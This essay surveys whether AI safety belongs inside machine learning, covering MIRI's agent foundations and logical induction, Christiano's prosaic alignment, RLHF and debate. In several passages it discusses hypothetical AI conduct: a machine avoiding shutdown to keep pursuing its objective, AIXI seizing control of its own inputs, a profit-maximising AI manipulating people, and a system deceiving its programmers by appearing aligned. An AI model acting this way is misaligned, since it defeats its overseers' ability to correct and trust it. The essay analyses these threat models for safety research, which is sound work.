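# Should AI safety be a subfield of machine learning or a separate research community?

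## The question and the two styles of research

AI safety is research meant to prevent harm from AI systems. Machine learning (ML) is both the practice of building AI systems by training them on data or feedback and the community of researchers who do this. Since about 2000, people who expect AI to become far more capable and fear severe harm from it have disagreed about how the two should relate. One camp wants safety research to use ML methods and pass peer review at ML conferences. The other has developed its own theory among researchers outside the field, partly because its members doubt that ordinary ML research leads to the right questions.

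In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) explain that the question matters because the borders of a discipline affect what its members read, whom they work with, how they evaluate each other's results and whom politicians treat as experts.

### What machine learning researchers reward

In a typical machine learning project, a researcher trains a model and then tests it on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A model is a program with many internal values, which training adjusts until the program's outputs fit the data. If the model scores higher than earlier methods, the result is probably publishable. The researcher submits a paper to NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR, annual conferences that play the role of leading journals in other fields, and a few anonymous reviewers recommend accepting or rejecting it. After that, citations strongly influence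 how much the paper counts for jobs and grants.

Most benchmarks measure capabilities, meaning what a system can do, regardless of whether it does what anyone intended. *The Need for ML Safety Researchers*, a 2018 blog post, unkindly describes most machine learning researchers as caring about little beyond finding the best new design for some benchmark task. This is one blogger's impression, but the post also contains a reason for the habit. Deep learning, the training of large layered networks, advanced almost entirely through experimental results, and theorists can guarantee little about its most successful methods. Researchers in such a field tend to find a score that anyone can reproduce more convincing than an argument.

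### One problem from each style

Alignment is the part of AI safety concerned with making a system pursue what its developers or users intend. Researchers in agent foundations approach it by using mathematics and philosophy to study what reasoning, decision and goal-directed behaviour are, without reference to any particular training method. The main centre for this work until 2024 was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, whose staff called the core of their programme "highly reliable agent design".

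Consider a system that can rewrite itself and acts only when it can prove, in some formal theory T, that the action is safe. Suppose it is to build a successor that follows the same rule with the same T. To approve the successor in the obvious way, it must prove in T that whatever T proves safe really is safe. Löb's theorem, a close relative of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, blocks this. For any statement φ, if T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", then T proves φ. So a system that could approve its successor this way could also prove every action safe, including disastrous ones. It can still approve a successor that reasons in a weaker theory, but then each generation can prove less than the one before. The problem involves no trained model, and it is hard to imagine a benchmark for it.

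Prosaic alignment starts from the assumption that advanced AI will come from scaling up known machine learning methods, without new insight into the nature of intelligence. Paul Christiano made the best-known case for this approach. A typical problem is how to supervise such systems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's outputs, a second model called the reward model learns to predict their preferences, and training pushes the first model towards outputs that the reward model rates highly. As Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out, the method is useful because judging an answer to a complex task is often easier than writing one. The method loses this advantage once supervisors can no longer judge the model's work.

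One proposed remedy is debate, in which two systems, often copies of the same model, argue over an answer and the supervisor only has to decide who won. Researchers can test such schemes today by "sandwiching". They pick a task at which the model is better than the supervisor but worse than an expert, let the supervisor try to get good behaviour out of the model, and have the expert mark the result. This suits machine learning well because the experiment produces a score. Researchers hope the schemes will also work on tasks for which no expert exists, but this has not been shown.

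### Two questions that people run together

Whether theory or experiment will do more for safety is a research question, and a person can answer it independently of the institutional question of whether that research should be done in machine learning departments or elsewhere. For example, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), published in the mainstream *AI Magazine*, listed the problem of the self-rewriting system among its long-term priorities, though the problem may seem to belong to researchers outside the field. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the field's standard textbook, described a version of it for a general audience in Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015). He said it would be fairly easy to prove that a program playing Atari games will never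 change its goal of raising the score. The proof gets harder for a machine that can physically reach whatever produces the score.

All four combinations of style and location exist. "Inside" means here that the work goes through machine learning's own conferences and reviewers.

| | Inside mainstream ML | Outside mainstream ML |
|---|---|---|
| **Empirical** | RLHF: training a model on people's comparisons of its outputs | Early mechanistic interpretability: tracing the computations inside trained networks, with results published on web pages |
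| **Theoretical** | Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning: a game in which a machine must learn what a person values | MIRI's work on systems that reason about their own successors |

The theoretical work inside machine learning is the least familiar of these. An ordinary reinforcement learning system receives a score and learns to raise it. In inverse reinforcement learning, the system observes behaviour and infers what score the behaviour seems to aim at. Russell's example for Quanta Magazine was a household robot that watches its owner stumble out of bed and grind coffee beans, and learns that coffee is part of what people value in the morning. Russell's slides, *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*, sketch a cooperative version in which the person and the machine play a game whose equilibria are best for the person. The machine begins with very broad uncertainty about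 the person's payoffs, so it explores cautiously. This is mathematical work with theorems, and NeurIPS accepted a paper on it in 2016.

Safety teams inside AI companies combine the two styles. In *A tale of two research communities* (University of York, 2020), Francis Rhys Ward lists DeepMind and OpenAI beside MIRI and Russell's centre at Berkeley as homes of the same safety community. Company researchers run machine learning experiments, often on models that few academics could afford to train, and send many papers to the usual conferences. They also publish on company websites without external review, take some of their problems from the outside community, and work for employers that earn money from capabilities.

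### From the Singularity Institute to Puerto Rico

MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute, a small non-profit without university backing. Mainstream AI researchers occasionally considered the subject. For example, AAAI, the field's main scientific association, held a panel on long-term AI futures in 2008–09. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the worry to a wide audience with his book *Superintelligence*.

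Several prominent AI researchers dismissed concerns about superintelligent AI around 2015, and Russell later collected their arguments in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*. Andrew Ng compared the concern to fear of overpopulation on Mars. Yann LeCun, then director of AI research at Facebook, said that machines will have no instinct for self-preservation unless people build one in. Russell answers that when to start on a problem depends on how long the solution takes, and that a machine with almost any objective has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it cannot reach the objective afterwards.

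Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, objected instead to who held the concern. In an exchange quoted in *The Need for ML Safety Researchers*, he said that the people who shared Elon Musk's fears were philosophers, social scientists and writers, and that among AI scientists the idea was "very much a fringe argument". By that reasoning, the safety community's position outside AI science counted against its claims, whatever their content.

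In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new non-profit organisation, brought AI researchers and safety advocates together at a conference in Puerto Rico. This was field-building, deliberate work to increase the number, skill and standing of researchers on a subject. Russell drafted an open letter based on a priorities document that he and colleagues had written with input from the attendees. They argued that a non-negligible chance of human-level AI was enough to justify the research, just as a small chance of fire justifies home insurance. Much of their list is recognisable computer science: proving that a program meets its specification, checking that the specification is the right one, keeping attackers out, and keeping a person able to intervene. One of their examples is a robot vacuum cleaner that is told to clean up as much dirt as possible, and so keeps dumping its dirt and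 cleaning it up again.

Over 8,000 people signed the letter, and Quanta Magazine reported that they included leading researchers at Google, Facebook and Microsoft. By the end of March, about 300 research groups had applied for a share of the money Musk gave for such work. Signing a letter takes little effort, and few people would disagree that AI systems "must do what we want them to do". The applications are better evidence that researchers would take up safety if someone paid for it, though people apply for grants for many reasons. Russell concedes that some in the mainstream AI community dismiss the concern, in the abstract of a Cambridge lecture that Krakovna (2015) reproduced that June in *Stuart Russell on the long-term future of AI*.

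### Bridges that stay up

Russell's own view of where safety belongs goes further than the letter. He wrote on his website, in a passage quoted in Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, that the field had assumed for over fifty years that more intelligence is better. In a piece for the online magazine Edge, he criticised AI researchers for working on how to maximise a utility function, the formal statement of what a system should achieve, while treating the function itself as supplied from outside. When the outcome is bad, they can say that the function was wrong and the system did its job. Russell rejects this excuse because nobody would accept it from a person. In another text, which the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford quoted, he compared value alignment to the containment of a fusion reaction. Fusion researchers treat containment as part of their own job, and he thought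 AI researchers should treat alignment the same way.

People who think safety belongs within machine learning often compare it to bridge building. Nobody divides civil engineers into those who build bridges and those who study bridges that stay up, because making a bridge that survives a storm is part of the job. Pushmeet Kohli, a research leader at DeepMind, has used this comparison to argue that making AI robust and reliable is part of getting it to work at all, rather than a side project. If this view is right, the existence of a separate safety community is a sign that AI engineering is still immature.

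Russell wants mainstream AI itself to change, which would take more than safety researchers sending their papers to the existing conferences. *Demanding and Designing Aligned Cognitive Architectures* (2021) contrasts his call to reshape the foundations of AI, away from reward maximisation, with calls for more safety research that would keep those foundations. Russell also ends his slides by demanding "a fundamental change in the way the field defines itself".

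The comparison is also weak in one respect, because bridge-builders worry about collapse partly because everyone can see it and clients and courts punish it. Andrew Barto, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, used the same comparison to criticize the AI community in an interview for *Why They're Worried* (2023). He said that a civil engineer with a new kind of bridge would not just build one and let the public try it, and that the AI community is not sensitive enough to such standards. Russell expects commerce to help. He told Quanta Magazine that people will stop buying domestic robots after one or two put the cat in the oven. That incentive helps prevent failures that happen early and in public, but it does much less to prevent the kind that worried MIRI and Bostrom, which appears only in systems more capable than any yet tested.

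### What the mainstream might do to safety

Sceptics of doing safety research within machine learning point to the field's incentives. Russell and colleagues observe that once a technique is good enough to sell, even small gains in performance are worth large sums, and the money attracts more research. The sceptics' concern is that safety research in this setting can drift away from the original problems even when everyone acts in good faith. A doctoral student who needs a paper this year picks the version of a safety problem that has a benchmark. Reviewers like methods that raise the score, and other students cite her and try to beat her result. After a few rounds, there is a large literature on the benchmark, and hardly anyone is working on the original problem, which never had a score.

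According to *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, whose author was a founding research director of the UK government's AI safety institute, people worried about human extinction adopted the phrase "AI safety" around 2015 to gain legitimacy, since it also covered matters such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing. That seems to have partly worked, but it also blurred the phrase so much that some of the same people later promoted "AI existential safety" to get the old meaning back. This is weak evidence of absorption, because the safety side broadened the phrase itself and only a label changed. Judging whether research problems change in the same way requires looking at the research itself.

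Separation also has a drawback, because a safety method prevents no harm until the people who train the models use it. People who want safety research inside machine learning point to computer security, where, they say, one group builds dangerous products and another, horrified, patches the most obvious holes.

### What "AI safety" covers

Part of the disagreement is over what "AI safety" means. Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend the broadest definition, which covers any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI, including work on bias, privacy and misinformation. They find that many in the field use the term only for work on catastrophic harm from future systems, a usage they trace to MIRI, among others. Other researchers treat AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, the discipline of identifying hazards, estimating their likelihood and reducing them. *AI Safety for Everyone*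 (2025) lends this view some support by likening AI research on reliability and robustness to long-standing concerns in aviation and nuclear power. But Ward, who had worked on the assurance of autonomous systems before turning to human values, described safety engineers and the people worried about smarter-than-human AI as two communities with much to learn from each other.

The definition of AI safety can determine whether it belongs within machine learning before anyone looks at evidence. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group in Washington, defines AI safety as "an area of machine learning research", which excludes agent foundations. The engineering definition excludes theoretical arguments like Bostrom's because they use no engineering method. Under the broadest definition, much safety research is already part of machine learning, and the separate community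 accounts for only a small share of the total. People who debate where the field belongs have mostly used "AI safety" to refer to severe harm from advanced systems, and the question is interesting only in that sense.

### What would count as success

A fair comparison uses the same three criteria for both paths. The first is whether a path produces useful results, such as a theorem, technique or measurement that somebody building or overseeing advanced AI could use. The second is whether it keeps capabilities externalities low. These are the increases in general capabilities that safety research causes as a side effect. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions better also makes it a better product, and so may bring more dangerous systems sooner. The third is whether it leads the people who build AI to take the risk seriously, because if they don't, good safety papers may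 go unused.

A funder such as Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025), for years a large source of money for this work, has to weigh persuading other researchers against the risk of speeding up capabilities. A small group that publishes little will speed up capabilities very little, but for much the same reason it will persuade few people. A technique adopted by thousands of machine learning researchers reaches far more of the field, but it may also speed up the AI progress its inventors feared. The tradeoff is hard to assess in both cases because nobody can observe how fast AI would have advanced if the same people had worked elsewhere.

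## MIRI and agent foundations outside the universities

MIRI ran the longest trial of safety research outside machine learning. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) set out the programme in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, a technical report that MIRI published itself. They asked how to build an agent that reliably pursues the goals people give it, how to specify good goals, and how to keep the agent cooperative while its programmers correct their mistakes. Most of the report deals with the first question, highly reliable agent design (HRAD), because it offered the most problems that researchers could start on immediately.

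### Why theory was to come first

Engineers usually gain confidence in a system by testing it. Soares and Fallenstein thought that this would not be enough for a system smarter than its designers. They illustrated the point with a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary search program to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The resulting design used the tracks on the circuit board as a crude radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. A simulation with only the features that seemed relevant would never have produced this design, so it would have given no warning of it. With a superintelligent system, the first such surprise could be catastrophic.

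MIRI's researchers wanted an explanation of why a system would behave well, in addition to a record of good behaviour. This requires stating exactly what problem the system should solve and explaining why this particular system solves it. People can work on the statement before the system exists, but the explanation has to wait. The researchers took computer chess as their model. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described ideal play as a search through the tree of all possible moves. No computer can build the whole tree, but a programmer who understands it knows what a practical shortcut is supposed to approximate. MIRI hoped to find a similar description of intelligence in general.

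Chess is a favorable example because its rules and winning condition are fixed and known. Soares and Fallenstein also admit that practice has often come before theory. They claim that certain insights have to come first when mistakes can kill people, and that ordinary AI research may not supply them, because poorly understood methods might be enough to produce superintelligence.

MIRI's researchers also picked their problems partly because few others were working on them. They left out program verification, which they call "absolutely crucial", because an active community was already studying it. MIRI's distance from mainstream research was therefore partly deliberate, since it saw less reason to work on a problem that ordinary AI research seemed likely to solve.

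### The four problems

**Induction by an agent that is part of the world.** In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff described an ideal way to learn from experience. A predictor guesses the next bit in a stream by considering every computer program that could be producing the stream, giving simpler programs more weight. No computer can carry this out in full, but it defines good prediction exactly. However, it places the predictor outside what it predicts, while a real AI runs on hardware inside the world. A real AI should therefore consider only worlds that contain it, and nobody knows how to define that set of worlds or which of them count as simple.

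Marcus Hutter extended Solomonoff's scheme to an agent called AIXI, which also acts and tries to maximise a reward. Its reward depends on what it observes, so it may get the most reward by seizing control of its own inputs. A designer could instead score the agent on the state of the world, for instance on how much diamond it contains. But then the designer has to identify diamond in the agent's model, which is hard if the goal refers to atoms and the model uses quantum physics.

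**Decision theory.** One way to define a good decision is to work out what would happen after each available action and choose the best. This is hard to apply to a deterministic program, because it will only ever take one of those actions and it is unclear what "would happen" if it took another. Suppose two copies of a program play a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Under standard causal reasoning, each copy should defect, because it can't physically affect the other's move and so treats that move as fixed. But the copies are bound to make the same move, so they do better by cooperating. It is much less clear what a program should do if its opponent runs the same algorithm in another programming language, or makes the same choice only 98% of the time. By 2014, Mihály Bárász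 and colleagues had solved part of this problem by writing programs that read each other's source code and base their moves on what they can prove about the opponent. Some of these programs reliably cooperate with each other and still can't be exploited by defectors.

A person may know exactly how a machine of ramps and levers works and still not know which chute a ball will come out of, because tracing its path takes too long. This is called logical uncertainty. Standard probability theory leaves it out by assuming that anyone who knows how the machine works also knows everything that follows from that.

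**Reasoning about successors.** An agent that designs a smarter successor cannot check what the successor would do in every situation, because if it could, the successor would not be smarter. It has to judge the successor's reasoning in general, and Löb's theorem makes this difficult in formal logic. Soares and Fallenstein say that many of the same difficulties reappeared in early probabilistic versions, though they concede that the obstacle may look like an artefact of formal logic because real agents will mostly reason with probabilities.

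### Logical induction

MIRI's best-known technical result is about logical uncertainty. Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. By the laws of probability, if A implies B, then B is at least as likely as A. If φ is true, every statement implies it, including "1 + 1 = 2". A perfectly consistent reasoner would then have to be as sure of φ as of 1 + 1 = 2, but a sensible person who has not computed the digit would give φ a probability of 10%.

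*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) replaced perfect consistency with a weaker requirement taken from betting. A classic argument for the laws of probability is that a bookmaker can offer anyone who breaks them a "Dutch book", a set of bets that loses them money whatever happens. But a bookmaker who knows even one logical fact that the reasoner doesn't can do the same, so only a reasoner who knew every logical fact would be entirely safe. *Logical Induction* requires safety only against bookmakers with limited computing time.

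In their set-up, the reasoner publishes a price between 0 and 1 for every mathematical statement on each day n. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 0.5 represents 50% confidence in the statement. A slow process keeps proving theorems as the days pass. A trader is a program that reads the prices so far and places orders, such as buying three shares of one statement and selling two of another. An efficient trader produces its orders in polynomial time, so the time it needs on day n grows no faster than a fixed power of n.

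The value of a trader's holdings depends on statements not yet proved or disproved. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore calculate that value in every "world" compatible with the theorems proved so far, where a world labels each statement true or false. If Tᵢ is the trader's order on day i and W is a world that remains possible on day n, the holdings are worth W(T₁ + … + Tₙ). The trader exploits the market if these values, across all days and all such worlds, never fall below some fixed amount but have no upper limit. A market meets the *logical induction criterion* if no efficient trader exploits it.

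For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 0.5 forever and a trader buys one share a day. The trader could in principle lose everything it has paid until the proof appears, but after that it gains a safe 50 cents on every share, so its profit grows without limit. Traders can also profit from statements that nobody will ever settle. Suppose "φ or ψ" can be proved but neither φ nor ψ can be proved on its own. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents each and ten of ψ at 30 cents each, for $5 in total. Once the proof of "φ or ψ" appears, the shares are together worth at least $10 in every world not yet ruled out.

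### The price of a far digit of π

The claim "the nth digit of π is a 7" has a price on day n, long before the slow process gets to that digit. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that this price keeps coming back to 0.15 as n grows. A trader starts with $1 and sells shares at that price, waiting each time for the digit to come out before it sells again. For every dollar it has, it sells a fifth of a share for 3 cents. If the digit is not a 7, it keeps the 3 cents. If the digit is a 7, it pays out 20 cents, a net loss of 17 cents.

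With a 7 in every tenth place, 1,000 sales turn the trader's first dollar into 1.03⁹⁰⁰ × 0.83¹⁰⁰ dollars, or about $2,900, and the sum keeps growing. The trader can never lose more than that dollar. So a price that keeps returning to 0.15 violates the criterion. A price that keeps returning to 0.05 also violates it, because a similar trader can profit by buying. The price of the nth claim on day n therefore has to approach 0.1 as n grows.

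This assumes that no efficient method can predict the digits better than chance. If one could, some trader would use it, and the prices would move towards 0 or 1. Even without such a method, the price of any single claim ends up at 0 or 1 after the process has settled that digit.

The full definition also requires a trader's orders to change continuously with the prices. Let χ be the statement "the price of χ is below 50 cents". χ is true and worth buying at any price below 50 cents, and false and worth selling at any price from 50 cents up. If a trader could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, no price would be stable. If its orders have to change smoothly, there is a price in between at which it neither buys nor sells. MIRI explains in a plain-language summary that the prices of such statements end up extremely close to 50%, and that no efficient method can tell whether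 they are slightly above or below.

Continuity also makes it possible to construct a market that meets the criterion. For any given trader, Garrabrant and colleagues can find prices at which it cannot profit from trading. They combine the traders into a single "supertrader", adding more every day, and set each day's prices so that the supertrader cannot profit either.

They had collected 17 properties that earlier writers wanted from good reasoning about logic. They designed the algorithm to have just two of these (a computer can run it, and no efficient trader can exploit it) and proved that ten more follow. One of the ten is that the reasoner learns patterns before it can prove them. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but nobody can prove this in general. For large enough n, the reasoner will be confident by day n that the output for input n is one of the three, however long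 the program takes to run. Another is that the reasoner comes to trust its future beliefs more than its current ones, which is some progress on the problem of successors.

MIRI's *New paper* (2016) described the logical induction algorithm as "computable (though inefficient)", and Garrabrant and colleagues called it "ultimately impractical". It wastes computing power, it cannot choose which questions to work on, and its guarantees hold only in the long run, with only weak bounds on how long that takes. Logical induction is a strong theorem on an old philosophical problem, but people who build AI cannot do much with it. For the same reason, it has probably done little to advance capabilities. Garrabrant and colleagues note that the algorithm strongly resembles some popular machine learning algorithms, and they cite reviews of methods that combine many predictors. The work differed from machine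 learning more in its purpose than in its mathematics.

### What HRAD would have to achieve

MIRI's supporters gave several explanations of how work such as proving theorems about logical uncertainty would make an actual AI safe, and critics sometimes attacked an explanation that the supporters had not given. Rice and Manheim (2022) distinguished four cases for the research in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*.

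| Case | What HRAD would provide | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Incidental utility | Some knowledge useful for safety | HRAD helps a little, even if other research helps more |
| Deconfusion | Clearer ideas about agents and reasoning | Clearer ideas help with alignment even without an exact theory, and alignment is hopeless without them |
| Precise specification | An exact theory for building at least one safe system from the ground up | Such a theory exists, and people can use it to align an AI |
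| Prediction | An exact theory of roughly what any agent will do, even one trained by methods nobody understands | Such a theory exists and covers every kind of agent |

Rice and Manheim find that several people at MIRI argued for deconfusion. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, compared aligning AI without this understanding to building a Moon rocket before anyone has invented calculus. Rice and Manheim find no MIRI researcher who argued for prediction, though Daniel Dewey of Open Philanthropy may have been criticising that argument. John Wentworth, an independent researcher, defends it.

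Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, objects that HRAD is too many steps away from the systems people will build. The theory would have to improve machine learning methods, and those methods would then have to make an advanced AI safer. He thinks theories like those in physics can remain useful through both steps, but that MIRI's theories will always be too imprecise. Paul Christiano expects the details of good reasoning to be messy, which would rule out an elegant theory. Dewey's objection applies even if such a theory exists. He points out that AIXI and Solomonoff induction are very close to HRAD in style and do not seem to have been applicable to real systems. The inefficiency of logical induction, which appeared shortly before he wrote this, supports his objection.

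The easiest case to defend for highly reliable agent design (HRAD) research is that it has incidental benefits. But such benefits can't justify putting HRAD ahead of other work, and its defenders still have to answer the worry that it speeds up AI capabilities. Wei Dai, who invented a decision theory that MIRI studied closely, gave that worry as a reason for ending his own decision theory research.

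Rice and Manheim also write the argument for HRAD as a logical formula with three conditions: AI safety matters, safety research within machine learning is unpromising, and at least one of the three stronger cases holds. The argument therefore depends on a pessimistic view of safety research within machine learning. Someone who thinks both kinds of research might succeed has reason to support both, and Rice and Manheim report that most people in the debate favour such a mix.

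### How MIRI published, and what became of it

MIRI's researchers wrote mostly for readers who already shared their concerns. The MIRI work cited in the 2014 agenda consists mainly of technical reports, with a few papers from a specialist conference on artificial general intelligence. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) presented a short version of logical induction, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, at a conference on rationality and knowledge, also outside machine learning.

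According to Rice and Manheim, none of the academic disciplines that HRAD touches has embraced it or fully evaluated it. This is partly because philosophers who study decision theory mostly compare two established theories, whereas HRAD researchers worked almost entirely on a new one of their own. MIRI's practice of publishing technical reports probably didn't help, since no referee has to read them. Open Philanthropy commissioned outside reviews of MIRI's papers, and Nate Soares replied to them.

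In 2018 MIRI began keeping most of its new research private by default, for fear that the results might help others build more powerful AI. Soares and Fallenstein had already conceded in 2014 that progress on their topics might make it easier to design intelligent systems in general. Secrecy addressed that danger but prevented outsiders from checking the research. MIRI later admitted that the undisclosed work had stalled. This is only weak evidence against agent foundations, which MIRI continued to write about in public, for example in *Embedded Agency* by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant (2019).

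MIRI had planned to have alignment theory ready before engineers needed it. In 2024 it made policy and public communication its priority because it no longer expected technical research to solve alignment in time. Its agent foundations researchers left, and theoretical work continued elsewhere.

### The 2026 dispute over the strategy

In August 2026 Richard Ngo, who joined DeepMind in 2018 and later turned to agent foundations, defended MIRI's original approach. He argued that science advances through new concepts that replace old ones, and that agent foundations is the only part of alignment research that consistently aims at this. Most other alignment work improves existing systems step by step, and he thinks its effects on the world are much harder to foresee.

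Wei Dai replied that MIRI's own strategy had been bad. For years MIRI had planned to build a self-improving AI itself, with a small team that might have included only one philosopher. Dai argued that if Open Philanthropy had given MIRI more money in 2016, it would have been funding that attempt. Ngo asked how he knew that MIRI still had this plan by then. Dai pointed to statements from around 2013, the lack of any clear retraction, and what Jessica Taylor, who worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, later told him about efforts to recruit people for a serious push towards advanced AI. This evidence is suggestive but second-hand. Dai also acknowledged that by 2016 MIRI was turning towards an AI with a more limited task.

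Ngo's main answer was that the plan failed gracefully, because its first step was to solve agent foundations before anyone spent large sums on systems they did not understand. MIRI never completed that step, so it never built anything dangerous. If it had succeeded, it would have understood agency much better before deciding what to do next. This is a good reason to do the theory first, but it does little to justify having a small private team build the AI afterwards, since all the safety Ngo describes comes from the team never getting that far.

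The dispute also matters for how agent foundations was supposed to affect the world. If MIRI planned to build the AI itself, it could apply its own theory without needing to convince machine learning researchers. Otherwise, it depended on other developers to use the theory, and it had done little to persuade them.

An early contributor to the mathematics of cooperating programs still loves agent foundations as mathematics and philosophy, but sees little connection between it and aligning the AI systems that companies are developing now. Another critic thought intelligence was too complicated for theories like those of physics. Ngo replied that motion also looked hopelessly complicated before Newton, though he accepted that not every field has turned out to be so simple. Critics also asked why deep conceptual progress would help alignment more than capabilities. Ngo said he had intuitions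 about this but had not yet filled a gap in the argument.

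## Christiano's case for working on present-day machine learning

Paul Christiano had written several agent foundations papers before he turned to prosaic alignment, which is the problem of aligning artificial general intelligence (AGI) built with existing methods. An AGI is a system that can do roughly whatever a person can do. In *Prosaic AI Alignment*, Christiano (2016) argued that alignment researchers should probably give the largest share of their attention to the scenario in which developers build AGI this way.

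### The premises

**AGI might come from known methods.** In 2016 Christiano put the chance of this at more than 10%. His main evidence was that over the previous 30 years, learning algorithms with plenty of data and computing power had done surprisingly well compared with programs based on their designers' attempts to understand thinking.

A 10% chance doesn't obviously justify the largest share of a field's effort, so Christiano gave further reasons. He argued that any other kind of AGI would probably use many of the same techniques, so the work would carry over. He also thought that an AGI built soon was more likely to be prosaic, and he guessed that an hour of alignment work is worth perhaps ten times as much if AI arrives within 15 years as it is if AI arrives later. If the chance of an early arrival were 20%, a number invented for illustration, the early scenario would have a weight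 of 0.2 × 10 = 2 and the late one a weight of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so the early scenario would account for about 70% of the value of the work. The factor of ten is only a rough guess based on diminishing returns, and the result depends heavily on it.

Christiano expected developers to train a prosaic AGI by reinforcement learning, which works best with a reward that a computer can easily calculate, such as profit. He imagined a company run entirely by software that maximises the company's profit. It might make cheaper widgets, but it might also manipulate people and influence government policy. Its shareholders benefit as long as they control its hardware and its reward, and the law is stronger than the company. Once neither holds, they need the software to care about their actual interests, and nobody knew how to train it to do that.

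Developers could agree to keep their systems weak enough to control, but anyone who broke the agreement would gain an economic advantage. A few defectors with very powerful systems might quickly overtake the careful majority. Christiano thought humanity could probably cope with this, but he considered the risk unacceptable.

The commenter TurnTrout later objected that a system trained on a reward does not necessarily end up pursuing it. TurnTrout argued that rewards shape how a system thinks, so well-chosen ones might produce a system that does what people want. Christiano agreed with the first point but answered that nobody knows which rewards would do that. His premise is therefore that people don't know how to choose such rewards, which is easier to defend than a claim that it can't be done.

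**Building AGI may not teach anyone how to align it.** If AGI is prosaic, its developers by definition learn nothing fundamentally new about intelligence by building it. They find out which network design works and which training tricks help, and they get a real system to experiment on. Christiano thought this might let alignment researchers work several times faster, but would not take them from having no idea how to proceed to having a solution.

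### Two objections Christiano answered

Some people said useful work had to wait until researchers knew what powerful AI would look like. Christiano replied that if prosaic AGI is plausible, they may already know. He also put a limit on how much they could lose by not knowing the details. Suppose the right approach to alignment depends entirely on which of several network designs wins, and the most likely design has a one-in-four chance. A researcher who works only on that design has the same chance of doing useful work, so knowing the winner in advance would make the research at most four times as productive. In general, the limit is 1/p, where p is the probability of the most likely option. Christiano thought only large design choices were likely to matter this much, and there are few of those to choose from.

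The other objection came mainly from MIRI, where some researchers believed that aligning a prosaic AGI was probably infeasible. Christiano thought nobody could be confident of this, because it is a claim about every method that anyone might ever invent, like the claim that nobody can break into a certain computer system. He also argued that the work would be valuable even if they were right. Researchers might learn why the problem is so hard, and they would know that nobody could quickly catch up on alignment after building AGI, so safety would depend on coordination between developers. He suspected that AI researchers would need strong evidence that alignment was infeasible before they seriously considered building AI in another way.

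This second answer is weaker than it looks, because if researchers try for ten years and find no method, pessimists will say none exists and optimists will ask for another ten years. But the answer gives MIRI's side a reason to want ML researchers to work on alignment, since they are the ones who would have to be convinced.

### From machine learning systems to machine learning researchers

Christiano drew no conclusion about where alignment research should take place, but others could use his argument to place it within machine learning. If the dangerous systems will be ML systems, the people who train such systems have relevant skills and can experiment on smaller versions now. The essay *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* takes this view, calling the supervision of superhuman systems "an ML problem, one we can do real science on".

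In 2016, Christiano's argument was a better reason to think about ML systems than to hire people who train them. He said that two alignment proposals he found appealing needed good ideas before anyone would know which experiments to run. He also thought that such proposals depended only weakly on network designs and training methods, which are what ML researchers know best. His argument became a stronger reason to hire ML researchers once language models gave them something to test their ideas on.

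### Failures that appear only in dangerous systems

MIRI's side doubts that such tests can show whether a system will still behave well once it is capable enough to be dangerous. Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, accepts that people can learn a great deal from weak systems, but argues that above some level of capability a misaligned system would kill everyone. Its developers could not learn from the mistake and try again, so they would have to succeed on what he calls the "first critical try". They can't train a system on outputs that kill them, so they have to train it while it is still harmless and rely on its good behaviour to carry over to very different conditions.

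Some problems may not exist until then. Yudkowsky's example is a system that deceives its programmers by changing its behaviour to look more aligned. Lacking better information, he guesses that about half of all alignment problems would naturally first appear after systems had begun to do this. He concedes that researchers could deliberately produce some of these problems earlier, in the laboratory. But they would have to foresee all the dangerous ones, reproduce them, and find solutions that still work in far more capable systems, and he doubts that they can do all this.

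A month later Soares, in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, applied a similar worry to the research of the day. He expected a "sharp left turn", when a system's abilities suddenly extend far beyond its training but its alignment does not. He compared this to human evolution, in which natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, but people invented birth control once they were intelligent enough. He thought that most newcomers to alignment missed this problem, and that many studied local features of current models that had little to do with it.

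Soares's exchange with Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman shows what the two sides disagree about. Armstrong and Gorman were working on image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories. In their test, a classifier learns from labelled pictures of faces with words written on them, and the words always match the expressions. It then gets unlabelled pictures in which they don't match, such as a smiling face with "SAD" written on it. It should detect that either the face or the word could explain the labels, and prompt a person to choose which one matters. Armstrong sees this as a small version of the AGI problem, because a goal that was clear in familiar situations becomes ambiguous as a system learns more about the world. After many years on the problem, he had concluded that philosophy and mathematics had gone as far as they could, at least for now, and that experiments would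 lead to new theory.

Soares was glad to have people build such tools, but he did not see how they would help anyone make a far more capable system pursue a chosen goal. Rob Bensinger, who helped edit Soares's essay, said that aligning a classifier and aligning an AGI are as different as building a safe bridge and building a safe elevator.

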